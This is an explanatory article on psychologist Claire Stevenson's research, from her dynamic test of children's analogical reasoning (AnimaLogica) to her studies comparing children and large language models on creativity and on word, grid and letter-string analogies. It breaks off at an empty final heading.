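# Claire Stevenson: from testing children's reasoning to testing AI

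## Who is Claire Stevenson, and what did her doctorate show about children's reasoning?

Claire Stevenson is a developmental psychologist and methodologist in the Psychological Methods group of the University of Amsterdam, where she studies how intelligence and creativity develop. In recent years she has compared children and adults with large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as those behind ChatGPT that are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the University of Amsterdam's *Research on AI in the spotlight* (2021), she said she was trying "to test human intelligence in AI, and test AI intelligence in children".

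According to the CV in her doctoral thesis, *Puzzling with Potential* (2012), Stevenson finished a psychology degree at Leiden University with honours in 2001, after writing a master's thesis on how kindergartners come to understand multiplication. An internship with a school psychologist made her want to measure and train children's thinking on a larger scale. That drew her to educational technology, so she began studying computer science at Leiden in 2002 and soon afterwards was working as a software developer. Her software work was not mainly about children's thinking, and in 2007 she returned to Leiden for a doctorate with Wilma Resing, who had already built a test of children's learning potential, and the psychometrician Willem Heiser. She defended the thesis on 13 September 2012, by which time she was a postdoctoral researcher in educational neuroscience at the VU University Amsterdam.

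### Testing what a child can learn

The thesis is about analogies, problems of the form A:B::C:? in which the solver must find the item that relates to C as B relates to A. The University of Amsterdam's *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025) gives two examples. The first is "body is to feet as tree is to ...?", where the answer is "roots", and the second is "horse is to stable as chicken is to ...?". A child who answers "chicken coop" has worked out that a stable is where a horse lives and applied that relation to the chicken. This is called a relational answer. A child who answers "egg" has ignored the horse and the stable and given an associative answer, one that goes with "chicken" in memory.

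Intelligence tests have long used problems of this kind, often with figures in place of words. Usually the child gets a short instruction and perhaps an example, and then works alone. Psychologists call this static testing. It measures what a child has already learned, and it predicts school results reasonably well. But it may underestimate children who have had less opportunity to learn, or who take the test in a second language.

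Dynamic testing includes training in the test to measure how well someone learns as well as what they already know. Two children may fail the same problem, but one needs a single hint to solve it while the other needs an adult to go through it step by step. A static test, which includes no training, gives them the same score. The idea of dynamic testing goes back to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in the difference between what a child can do alone and what they can do with help.

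Dynamic tests had existed for decades by 2007, but few schools used them. They took a long time to give, and the statistics behind their measures of learning were poor. Stevenson designed a new one, AnimaLogica, to address both problems.

### How AnimaLogica works

Each problem is a two-by-two grid. Three boxes hold drawings of animals, and the child has to work out what belongs in the empty one. Six things can change from box to box: the kind of animal, its colour, size and position, the direction it faces, and the number of animals. Problems with more changes are harder.

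Here is an invented example with three changes. The top row shows a large red elephant and then a small blue elephant. The bottom row starts with a large red horse. The animal shrinks and turns blue from left to right, and changes from an elephant to a horse from top to bottom, so the answer is a small blue horse. A child who answers with a small red horse has missed one change and given a partial answer. A child who copies the small blue elephant from the box above, or the large red horse from the box to the left, has made a duplication error, which is common among young children who do not yet understand what they have to do in an analogy task.

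The test begins with a pretest, in which the child gets no help or feedback. Two training sessions follow. In these the examiner uses graduated prompts, a fixed series of hints from general to specific, each given only when the child fails without it:

1. The examiner asks how the child solved such a problem before, and explains the task in more detail.
2. The child gets a card with the general steps: look closely, think about how the animals change, apply this to the empty box, check.
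3. The examiner works through the card with the child, pointing and asking what changes from here to here.
4. The examiner sums up the changes across and down.
5. The examiner builds the answer with the child, one feature at a time ("What color should the elephant be?").

Once the child has the answer, the examiner asks the child to explain it and moves on to the next problem. The number of prompts indicates how much teaching the child needs, and the last prompt indicates what kind. The test ends with a posttest, which the child again takes without help. In the later versions, the posttest repeats the pretest problems with other animals and colours, so that the changes are the same but the child cannot simply remember the answers. The whole test takes about 80 minutes, spread over weekly sessions. Stevenson varied the plan somewhat from study to study. She started with paper booklets and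 animal cards, then moved to a computer on which children dragged the animals into the empty box.

### Why counting right answers misleads

Psychometricians have objected since at least the 1960s to the obvious measure of learning, the number of correct answers on the posttest minus the number on the pretest. Both scores contain some luck, and subtracting removes much of the ability they share but not the luck, so the difference can be largely noise. Four extra correct answers also need not mean the same thing for a child who started with three as for a child who started with sixteen.

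Stevenson turned to item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability and the item's difficulty (an item is a single problem on the test). The simplest of them is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = exp(ability − difficulty) / (1 + exp(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. Ability minus difficulty is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so the scale is measured in log-odds.

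Suppose a test has 20 items, all equally difficult. A child who goes from 8 correct to 12 moves from odds of 8 to 12 to odds of 12 to 8, a gain of about 0.81 log-odds units. A child who goes from 15 correct to 19 moves from odds of 3 to 1 to odds of 19 to 1, a gain of about 1.85. Both children answer four more items correctly, but the second child's gain is more than twice as large on the Rasch scale.

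This doesn't make a short test more informative. One lucky answer has a large effect near the top of the scale, where going from 18 to 19 correct adds 0.75 units, compared with 0.20 for going from 10 to 11. Stevenson chose moderately difficult items for her later test partly to keep children from scoring near the top. For several of the analyses, she also used an extension of the model by the psychometrician Susan Embretson. It estimates each child's ability at the pretest and the change after it, then uses their sum as the child's ability in the formula for the posttest.

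### How much the training helped, and whom

The thesis reports five experiments with AnimaLogica, and the University of Amsterdam's list of Stevenson's publications includes journal versions of all five, from 2013 to 2016. The experiment with the youngest children compared choosing an answer with building one. Stevenson, Heiser and Resing tested 111 children at two schools, with a mean age of five years and four months. During training, 36 children chose from five answers, 36 built the answer from animal cards, and the remaining 39 coloured mazes. Each trained child worked on only eight problems.

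Both kinds of training helped. By the first posttest the multiple-choice group had gained 1.18 log-odds units, the builders 0.98 and the maze-colourers, who had no training, 0.65. The untrained children therefore made more than half the gain of either trained group, presumably because they were taking the test a second time. Part of a child's gain on a dynamic test may therefore come from repeating the test rather than from teaching.

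The two trained groups did not differ reliably in how much they improved. During training, the children who built their answers needed more prompts but explained the correct answers better. Their typical mistake was a partial answer, while the multiple-choice group more often chose a duplicate. This difference may come from the format rather than from what the children learned, because a duplicate was among the printed options, while builders had to assemble one. However, all the pretests and posttests were multiple-choice, which may have hidden an advantage for the builders. Stevenson had children build their answers in her later training sessions, mainly because built answers reveal more of how a child went wrong.

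The next experiment took up the complaint that static tests are unfair to minority children. It involved 111 pupils from three inner-city schools, aged eight on average: 56 with two parents of Dutch nationality and 55 with at least one parent of another nationality. A third of the children trained with graduated prompts, a third practised the same problems without help, and a third coloured mazes. These are their average abilities in log-odds units, before and after:

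| Condition | Dutch background | Minority background |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated prompts | 0.10 → 0.83 | −0.11 → 0.72 |
| Practice without help | 0.22 → 0.66 | −0.19 → −0.05 |
| Maze colouring | 0.27 → 0.76 | −0.14 → 0.04 |

Children of Dutch background started with higher scores. Stevenson checked for items that put one group at a disadvantage and found none, so the gap does not seem to come from a few badly chosen problems. She found no significant difference between children of different backgrounds in how much they improved or in the number or type of prompts they needed.

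In the table, minority children gained slightly more than the others with prompts and much less without them, but this pattern was far from statistically significant (p = 0.60). If it were real, it would be a strong argument for dynamic testing, since a plain retest would miss what these children can learn. Each cell of the table contains only 18 or 19 children, so the failure to find a difference doesn't establish that children from the two backgrounds learn equally well either.

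In a larger experiment, reported in *Explanatory item response modeling of children's change on a dynamic test*, Stevenson, Hickendorff, Resing and colleagues (2013) tested whether children need the hints or only need to be told when they are wrong. The 252 children were between five and nine years old, with a mean age of seven. About half trained with graduated prompts. The others were told only whether each attempt was right or wrong, with some encouragement, and could try again.

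Overall, the chance that a child of average ability would solve an average item rose from 6 to 33 per cent. The odds of a correct answer rose about fourteenfold for the children given hints (a gain of 2.66 log-odds units) and about sevenfold for those given feedback (2.00 units). There was no untrained group, and some of both gains would have come from retesting alone. The experiment was designed to measure the difference between the two gains, and the hints produced the larger one.

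Each additional change in a problem cut the odds of solving it by more than half. Because the model estimated how much each child improved, Stevenson and her colleagues could also examine who improved most. Older children and those with better working memory (the ability to hold things in mind and work with them) scored higher on the analogies, but neither age nor working memory predicted improvement. Children with low pretest scores tended to gain more than those with high ones. From this, Stevenson concluded in her thesis that children with unused potential are more often found among the low scorers, where a static test would overlook them.

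### Where the learning stopped

A test of learning potential would be more useful if what children learned on it carried over to other problems. Psychologists call this transfer, and it is near or far depending on how different the new problem is. Stevenson looked for near transfer in 64 children aged seven and eight. Half trained on eight AnimaLogica problems with prompts, and the other half practised the same problems without feedback. Before and after these sessions, all the children also solved analogies made of geometric shapes, and seriation problems, in which they completed a series of numbers or figures. At the end they played teacher and made up an animal analogy for the examiner to solve.

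The trained children improved more than the others on AnimaLogica, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.05). Training made no difference on the geometric analogies or the seriation problems. This is a weak result for the test, since the geometric task requires the same reasoning and differs mainly in its pictures.

Stevenson's thesis offers a possible explanation, which is that children who take a pretest on the transfer tasks may practise wrong strategies that then may hinder them. She suggested leaving out those pretests in future and giving more training. More training seems to me more likely to help, because eight problems in a single session is very little.

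Children with higher pretest scores made up more complex analogies of their own, and Stevenson counts this as transfer in her thesis. But trained children did not do reliably better at this than those who had only practised, and able children would probably make up better analogies even if nothing had carried over.

In the thesis, working memory correlates with children's initial performance but has no relation to how much they improve. But in *Working memory as a moderator of training and transfer of analogical reasoning*, Stevenson, Heiser and Resing (2013) reported that, among the same 64 children, improvement on the animal analogies was somewhat related to visuo-spatial working memory, though not to verbal working memory. The larger experiment with 252 children found no relation between improvement and either kind of working memory. If there is an effect, it is probably small.

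### Predicting school results

The last experiment tested whether AnimaLogica's results help to predict how children do at school. The test takes 80 minutes, and it would have little practical use if it showed nothing more than a 20-minute pretest. Stevenson gave the full test, with graduated prompts, to 253 children aged six to eight from 18 schools. She collected their grades on national reading and maths tests from three weeks before the first session, about six months later and about a year later.

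She then put four AnimaLogica scores into one statistical model: the pretest, the change from pretest to posttest, the number of prompts and the made-up analogy. The change predicted both maths and reading, with odds ratios of 2.14 and 1.43 per unit. The pretest added almost nothing (1.02 and 1.11). The number of prompts predicted maths but not reading.

Stevenson concludes in her thesis that change is a better predictor than the static score, but this holds only when the other scores are in the model. Taken alone, the pretest correlated with maths at 0.40, 0.33 and 0.32 over the three school tests, and change at 0.25, 0.23 and 0.07. The two findings are compatible because low scorers tend to gain more, which hides the link between gains and grades. Among children who started at the same level, those who learned more during the test tended to have better grades. The number of prompts had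 the strongest simple correlation with maths, between −0.45 and −0.53, meaning that children who needed more help tended to have lower grades. It also correlated strongly with the pretest (−0.72), so it is hard to separate the contributions of the two.

The results a year later matter most for forecasting, and by then the simple correlation between change and school results had fallen almost to zero (0.07 for maths and 0.01 for reading). Only a little over half of the children still had grades on record at that point, because schools could choose which tests to give. The evidence that change measures something static tests miss is therefore reasonable for school results around the time of testing, but weak for results a year later.

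### A proposition about association

A Dutch doctoral thesis comes with a list of short propositions that the candidate should be ready to defend. Stevenson's first five refer to chapters of her own thesis. The ninth, which refers to a 1962 paper by Kendler and Kendler, is that "young children and other animals" reason by association, whereas humans can induce new rules.

Her experiments did not test this directly. Finding out whether a child is associating requires problems that offer an associative answer, and animal matrices are not well suited to that. AnimaLogica has no counterpart to "egg" among its possible answers. The closest is perhaps duplication, but a child may copy a neighbouring picture for reasons unrelated to association. The youngest children also used rules to some extent. The five- and six-year-olds solved 31 per cent of the pretest items on average, where guessing among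 five options would give 20, and about half of the items on the first posttest.

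## How did she come to test AI systems?

Stevenson came to AI through research on creativity. When she finished her thesis in 2012, she was working in Jelle Jolles's department at the VU University Amsterdam. *Research*, the publication list of her present group, the CreAI Lab, includes a 2015 article with Jolles on how children describe the way they multiply, a subject close to her master's thesis.

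She then became an assistant professor, first at Leiden and later at the University of Amsterdam, but the dates of both moves are uncertain. Her University of Amsterdam staff profile, *Dr. C.E. (Claire) Stevenson*, lists the Leiden post without a date. She had probably returned to Leiden by October 2014, because an article of hers from that month lists the university's Methodology and Statistics Department among the authors' addresses. By April 2017 she was publishing from Amsterdam's Psychological Methods group. She may have started there in September 2015, but the only source for that date is *Dr. Claire Stevenson* on ScholarLink, a site that compiles academic profiles.

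*Training creative cognition* (2014) came out of work with Eveline Crone's group at Leiden. Stevenson, Kleibeuker and colleagues examined whether people become more creative with practice, and whether teenagers gain more from it than adults. They used the Alternative Uses Test, in which people list as many unusual uses of an everyday object as they can. Researchers score the number of ideas (fluency), the number of different kinds of idea (flexibility) and their originality.

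The participants were 71 adolescents aged 13 to 16 and 61 adults, most of them in their twenties. All trained online in eight 20-minute sessions over two weeks. About a third thought up unusual uses for objects, a third listed ordinary characteristics (a shoe "fits on a foot"), and the rest practised switching between two rules for sorting shapes.

All three groups improved in fluency and originality. The adolescents gained more in originality than the adults, whichever training they had followed. The experiment is therefore little evidence that practising creative ideas helps more than practising something else. It had no untrained group, so some of the gain may come from taking the test twice, as with AnimaLogica. In the four-minute version of the test, everyone also got a tin can before the training and a brick after it, and a brick may be an easier object. A second study with Crone's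 group, published in 2017, used brain imaging to study the same kind of training in adolescents.

### Models of intelligence and creativity

In Amsterdam, Stevenson began to work with Han van der Maas, who builds mathematical models of intelligence. People who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists have usually explained this by a general intelligence that every part draws on. Network models instead explain it by separate abilities that help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow an arithmetic lesson more easily, for example, so abilities that were unrelated at first become correlated as the child develops. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017), which Stevenson co-wrote with three others, argued that such models could join the study of how thinking works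 with the study of how people differ, two branches of psychology that had long been separate.

Van der Maas also worked with data from online practice sites such as Math Garden, where schoolchildren solve problems matched to their level. Unlike a dynamic test, a practice site can record many children's work over years. Stevenson and van der Maas wrote several papers together on such data, including one on creative thinking in a numbers game.

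From 2019 she had a research fellowship from the Jacobs Foundation, which funds work on how children learn and develop. BOLD's *Claire Stevenson*, a contributor's page on a website about learning, gives its end date as 2021, but the acknowledgements in Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022), *Putting GPT-3’s Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, which the fellowship helped fund, give 2022. In her fellowship plan, published as the Jacobs Foundation's *Claire Stevenson*, she wrote that no existing theory explained how creativity develops. She proposed to build an online environment where children could practise creative problem-solving, use it to check which reported patterns in children's creativity hold up, and then derive a formal model. One of the questions she hoped to answer was whether you have to be smart to be creative.

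Stevenson, Baas and van der Maas (2021), in *A Minimal Theory of Creative Ability*, gave a theoretical answer to that question. Their theory is about what makes one person more creative than another, and leaves aside what happens in the mind during a creative act. They start from two assumptions. Creative work uses many of the mental abilities that intelligence tests measure, and it combines knowledge and skills that a person already has. From these they arrive at what they call a quasi formula:

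C (creativity) = I (intelligence) × E (expertise)

Because the two are multiplied, more of one can make up for less of the other, but not for a complete lack of it. A highly intelligent person who knows nothing about cooking will not be a creative cook, while a craftsman who cannot read may be very inventive in his own trade. Stevenson and her co-authors accept that many other things are associated with creativity, but they deny that any of these is essential or that there is a special creative talent.

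Several findings fit the theory. Scores on tests of divergent thinking (producing many different answers to an open question, as in the Alternative Uses Test) correlate with IQ at about 0.50. Eminent composers needed at least eight years of musical study before they wrote a masterwork. In many fields, a few people account for a large share of the achievements, as one would expect if intelligence is normally distributed and expertise is very unequal. But other theories that multiply several factors predict the same inequality, so this last finding is weak evidence for this theory over the others.

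Another of their examples is harder to reconcile with the formula. The verbal and figural parts of the widely used Torrance creativity test correlate below 0.10. Stevenson and colleagues explain this mainly by expertise, since a good writer need not be good at drawing, and partly by the unreliability of such tests. Under the theory, though, both parts should still depend on intelligence. If each correlated with intelligence at 0.50 and they had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at about 0.25 (0.50 × 0.50). The gap may arise because the figures come from different studies, or because intelligence matters less for these tests than the theory implies.

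The same article reports that divergent-thinking scores correlate at only 0.22 with people's creative achievements, which is a reason to be careful with the Alternative Uses Test. Stevenson still chose this test for GPT-3 a year later.

### "How much intelligence is there in artificial intelligence?"

In 1980 the AI researcher Roger Schank asked how much intelligence there is in artificial intelligence, in an editorial for the journal *Intelligence*. He observed that people who studied human intelligence and people who built AI had almost nothing to do with each other. He also thought that real intelligence was all about generalisation, the ability to use what one has learned in new situations, and that AI was weak at it. Van der Maas, Snoek and Stevenson returned to his question four decades later in *How much intelligence is there in artificial intelligence?* (2021).

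They begin with two reasons why a psychologist might ignore AI. One comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called some AI techniques "cognitive wheels". Wheels are an excellent way to move, but animals don't have them, so a biologist who studies animal movement learns little from wheels. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was a cognitive wheel. It evaluated 200 million positions per second, which no person can do, so psychologists could learn little from it about how people play chess.

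Van der Maas and colleagues reply that this is less true of newer systems, because they learn. The chess program AlphaZero played badly at first and improved over millions of games against itself. It combined an artificial neural network, a technique inspired by nerve cells, with reinforcement learning, which grew out of research on how animals learn from reward. Networks that recognise images also resemble the brain, in that their deeper layers correspond to later stages of visual processing in the cortex.

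Most of this evidence is about perception and learning from reward, and little of it shows whether machines reason as people do. The review's chess example suggests that they did not. In some blocked positions, a human player quickly sees that the side with more pieces cannot make progress, while the best programs of the time judged that side to be far ahead. Van der Maas was still cautious a year later. In *Ask the Expert* (Scholte and van der Maas, 2022), a column in the Amsterdam psychology magazine *Spiegeloog*, he wrote that these programs considered many more positions than people do, could not learn from instruction and lacked understanding.

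There are many AI systems, so intelligence researchers, who study differences between people, could study differences between machines too. This answers the other reason to ignore AI, which is that a single machine seems to have nothing to offer them. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero, had produced hundreds of thousands of versions with different networks and training. Researchers could test these versions as they test people, and see whether a general factor appears among them too. The statistics would hardly need to change, because the Elo system, which rates chess players, is almost identical to the Rasch model in Stevenson's thesis, with an opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty.

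The review found that AI did well on intelligence tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and speed. Some programs also reached human level on Raven's matrices, figure puzzles similar in form to AnimaLogica, but most of these programs could do only one kind of test. The review's clearest example is the Bongard problem, in which the solver must work out what distinguishes two sets of figures. On one large collection of these problems, people solved about 90 per cent and the best AI model solved 66 per cent. Another model, built on one of the most successful solvers of Raven-like puzzles, did no better than chance.

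Van der Maas, Snoek and Stevenson concluded that generalisation was still a weakness of AI, as Schank had said. They expected their overview to become outdated quickly, and one part did. At the time, no single system could take a whole intelligence test at human level, but large language models soon made it possible to give one system almost any test that can be put into words.

They also noticed that AI researchers had made large collections of reasoning puzzles for machines, but few had given them to people, and those who had seemed to have tested only adults. Stevenson was well placed to fill this gap. In her July 2021 interview with the University of Amsterdam, she said she planned to compare how children and AI solve reasoning tasks and Bongard problems, for instance in the online practice environment Oefenweb. She described AI's large memory and fast retrieval as the simpler form of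 intelligence, and said AI still struggled with the other form, abstract reasoning. She thought that if AI mastered analogies, it might find useful parallels between distant subjects, such as recovery from a disease and the fight against climate change.

She had informal results by June 2022, when van der Maas asked her in *Spiegeloog* about one-shot learning, or learning from a single example. In van der Maas and Stevenson (2022), *Ask the Expert*, she described a toddler who has seen one zebra in a picture book and recognises a real one at the zoo. AI models needed millions of images to do anything similar. She accepted that this comparison might be unfair, since children have also seen a great deal before they see their first zebra.

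She therefore turned to letter-string analogies and to children who were still learning the alphabet. In one problem, a b c changes to a c c d d d, and the child has to work out what p q r changes to. The likely answer is p r r s s s. The five- and six-year-olds she asked still confused p with q and b with d, but they solved every problem she showed them after one example. GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had failed many of these problems in 2021. The improved version of 2022 needed at least three examples for the p q r problem, and she suspected it had improved partly because its new training data included texts about such puzzles. She did not say how many children or problems there were, so this is more an anecdote than a result. She expected AI to need fewer and fewer examples, though she did not think it would understand things as people do. She also worried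 about biased and discriminatory output.

### A creativity test for GPT-3

The same month, Stevenson presented what she and her co-authors believed was the first systematic psychological assessment of a language model's creativity. They compared GPT-3 with 42 students at the University of Amsterdam on the Alternative Uses Test, using a book, a fork and a tin can. The students had taken the test earlier, in Dutch, with two minutes for each object. The researchers ran GPT-3 144 separate times, each time requesting nine or ten creative uses for one object. They had first tried different model versions, instructions and settings to find those that gave the best answers.

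The researchers translated the students' answers into English and removed numbering and stock phrases such as "can be used to make" to keep the judges from guessing which answers came from the model. After discarding invalid answers, they had 774 from the students and 781 from GPT-3. One student's uses for a tin can included a rattle and a reminder of Andy Warhol. One GPT-3 run suggested a herb garden, a wind chime and a miniature Zen garden.

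Two judges rated each answer's originality, usefulness and surprise from 1 to 5, without knowing where the answer came from. A computer also measured semantic distance, or how far apart the answer and the object are in ordinary language use. Researchers often use this as a rough measure of creativity. The table gives each difference as a regression coefficient, adjusted for the object and for each person or run giving several answers.

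| Measure | Who scored higher | Size of difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | Students | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| Surprise | Students | 0.14 | 0.050 |
| Semantic distance | Students | 0.10 | below 0.001 |
| Usefulness | GPT-3 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |

For the tin can, the students also scored higher on flexibility on average (F(1, 85) = 5.53, p = 0.021), a difference that accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Flexibility was the number of categories the answers fell into, based on a third set of judgements, divided by the number of answers. GPT-3's scores varied more from run to run.

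GPT-3's lead in usefulness was about three times as large as the students' lead in originality. Stevenson and colleagues still considered the students more creative, because people usually give originality more weight when judging creativity. In both groups, the more original answers tended to be less useful (correlations of −0.56 and −0.61). Both leads may therefore largely reflect GPT-3's safer and more practical answers. The evidence was weakest for surprise, where the researchers had expected a system built to predict the next piece of text to have the most trouble.

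The researchers had several doubts about whether the comparison was fair. The students were few, and all were Dutch speakers at one university. The students received minimal instructions, whereas the researchers had tuned the instructions for GPT-3, and some of the students' wit may have been lost in translation. GPT-3 may also have seen the test before. On other creativity tests, some of its answers seemed to be copied word for word from journal articles or manuals, so its training data probably contained many such tests. These problems would mostly have helped GPT-3, which makes the students' lead in originality more convincing and GPT-3's lead in usefulness less so. A more basic doubt was whether the Alternative Uses Test measures creativity at all.

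Stevenson and her co-authors thought it "only a matter of time" before GPT-3 caught up on this test. Its successors did so within about a year, at least on average. *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023, *Scientific Reports*) compared 256 people with three chatbots, one based on GPT-4. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, partly because people gave more poor answers, but the best human answers were as good as the chatbots' or better. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models Peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) found much the same with 14 models. All of them beat the average person on the Alternative Uses Test, but fewer than one in a hundred of their answers reached the level of the top tenth of human answers. The worry about training data applies even more to these later models, since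 by then there was far more text about the test to learn from.

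## How did language models do on analogies that children can solve?

In 2021, Stevenson and van der Maas had just described generalisation as a weakness of AI when Stevenson said she planned to give children and AI the same reasoning tasks. Her group has since published three such comparisons, using word analogies, coloured grids and letter strings. In each, the researchers looked at wrong answers as well as scores, because a mistake can show how a child or a model approached the problem.

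### Word analogies

The largest comparison is *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025). It uses the answers that 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 gave to 872 Dutch analogies on Prowise Learn, an online practice site for primary schools. The researchers removed 17 flawed analogies and gave the rest to eight language models. They also had 120 adults solve 30 analogies each. Each analogy had five possible answers, all related to its third word, so looking for a related word was not enough to identify the correct one.

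Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as the adults and better than children of any age. The other five models scored about as well as 12-year-olds. But a high score doesn't prove that a model used the relation. In "horse is to stable as chicken is to ...?", a model could ignore "horse" and "stable" and still choose "chicken coop" if it linked that option most closely to "chicken".

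To see how often this was possible, Johnson and colleagues deleted the first half of each analogy and asked only "chicken is to ...?", with the same five options. Random guessing would get 20 per cent correct. Then, for each model, they removed the items it had solved this way and recalculated its score on the remaining full analogies. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Model | Full analogy | Third word only | Full analogy, remaining items | 12-year-olds, same remaining items |
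|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 60 | 80 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 58 | 76 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 62 | 73 | 40 |
| Aya | 67 | 49 | 54 | 49 |
| XLM-V | 59 | 28 | 51 | 55 |
| Command-R | 57 | 42 | 50 | 53 |
| RobBERT | 56 | 29 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-3 | 55 | 31 | 47 | 52 |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association, as young children do, but that association doesn't fully explain the models' success. For the three best models, the figures support the second claim better than the first. When a model can choose the right answer from the third word alone, association would have been enough to solve the analogy, but the model may not have relied on it when given the whole analogy. Adults chose the right answer from the third word alone 57 per cent of the time, and few people would conclude from this that adults solve analogies by association.

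The remaining items are a better test, because on many of them association seems to lead to the wrong answer. Seven-year-olds solved 15 per cent of the items remaining for Claude, fewer than they would have got by guessing. Claude solved 80 per cent of them. The five weaker models solved about half of the items remaining for them, much like 12-year-olds.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, also left out analogies that a model could complete without the first pair. They tested three fairly small open models (Llama-2-13b, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B). The models sometimes failed because they had not picked up the relation, but often they had picked it up and did not apply it to the new word.

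The models' mistakes were also unlike the children's. When a model chose a wrong option, it was seldom the one most children chose. Models of the same type tended to choose the same wrong options. GPT-4o and Gemini made some of the same mistakes as the adults, but this finding is weak because only about four adults had solved each item.

### Coloured grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test both people and machines. The solver looks at examples of how coloured grids change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The original puzzles were too hard for children and for the language models of the time, so Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues made sixteen easier ones for *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?* (2024). Each has a single example, which gives it the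 same A:B::C:? form as a word analogy. Eight use three-by-three grids, and the other eight use five-by-five grids and ideas such as inside and outside.

Visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam solved the puzzles on tablets. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. The researchers left out people and models that failed to answer more than two items in a set, which left 144 people and 26 models for the small grids, and 88 people and 20 models for the larger ones. These are the average percentages correct:

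| Group | Small grids | Larger grids |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 3–5 | 17 | not tested |
| Ages 6–8 | 50 | 56 |
| Ages 9–11 | 74 | 74 |
| Age 12 and over | 80 | 65 |
| Language models | 33 | 12 |

On the small grids, the average model did better than the youngest children but worse than six- to eight-year-olds. The average covers very different systems, from small open models to GPT-4. The GPT models were among the best, and an open model called Platypus2-70B-instruct matched GPT-4 on the larger grids. Three of the larger puzzles were not solved by any model. The children's scores may be somewhat too high, since the museum was noisy and parents sometimes helped.

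An invented example helps explain the main kinds of error. A red square moves from the top left corner of a grid to the top right. The solver then gets a grid with a blue square in the bottom left corner and should answer with a blue square in the bottom right.

- A copy error leaves the blue square where it was. This is the duplication that Stevenson knew from young children's answers to AnimaLogica.
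- A concept error moves the square to the right place but makes it red. The solver has understood the idea and got a detail wrong.
- A matrix error combines the grids square by square, for example by showing all three coloured squares at once. Some models even seem to have done sums with the colour codes, such as purple (6) minus teal (4) equals orange (2).

Copying was the most common error among children up to age eight. It was also common among the models, though the GPT models rarely did it. People made many more concept errors than the models, which made more matrix errors, especially on the larger grids. Two of the puzzles had two valid solutions, one based on a spatial idea and one on deleting rows or columns. People chose the spatial solution in 115 of 141 cases, and the models chose it in one of seven.

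Opiełka and colleagues take this as evidence that the models miss the underlying concepts. Another possible cause is that the prompt gave the grids as digits, which suggest arithmetic in a way that colours do not. The researchers reply that GPT-4 Vision still made many matrix errors when it also saw pictures of the puzzles, but it had the digits too. Children and models may also make the same error for different reasons: a young child may copy a grid because the task is unclear, while a model trained to continue text may copy it because text often repeats itself.

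### One puzzle in three alphabets

For the third comparison, Stevenson worked with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. Mitchell had earlier worked on Copycat, a computer model of how people make analogies, with Douglas Hofstadter, who pioneered letter-string analogies. These puzzles require hardly any knowledge beyond the alphabet, and researchers can give them to a language model as plain text. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) used them to test transfer. Anyone who can solve a puzzle in the ordinary alphabet should also be able to solve it in an unfamiliar one, as long as they can see the order of the characters.

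The first of the five puzzles looks like this in the three alphabets:

| Alphabet | Example | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | `a b` → `a c` | `g h` → ? | `g i` |
| Greek | `α β` → `α γ` | `ζ η` → ? | `ζ θ` |
| Symbols | `* @` → `* %` | `~ $` → ? | `~ {` |

The rule is to replace the last character with the next one in the alphabet. In the Latin alphabet, i comes after h. Nobody knows the symbol alphabet by heart, so the solver has to consult the list, which begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. The character after `@` is `%`, which confirms the rule, and the character after `$` is `{`. The other four puzzles involve doubling characters, skipping one or going back one.

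The participants were 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine from a Montessori school. The children were told that the Greek letters and symbols were a secret code. The researchers ran each of four models about 55 times, on slightly shifted versions of the puzzles. The table gives the average percentages of correct answers.

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
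| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

With Latin letters, GPT-4o and Llama did better than the children, and the other two models did about as well. All four models got significantly worse with Greek letters and even worse with symbols, while the children's and adults' scores hardly changed.

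In December 2025 the University of Amsterdam published a press release about the study, with the results under the heading "Children score 67%, AI only 34%". The 34 per cent is the four models' average on the symbols. The release says the models sometimes scored below 20 per cent, but only Gemma's average was that low. It also says the children did even better with the symbols than with the Latin alphabet, but the difference was far from significant. It calls the four models some of "today's leading AI models", but the researchers had already reported results for all four in 2024.

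Stevenson explains in the release that "even young children intuitively understand that an alphabet is an ordered sequence". She says AI models "lack this abstract insight" and mainly recognise patterns in familiar situations.

### A failure of analogy or of counting?

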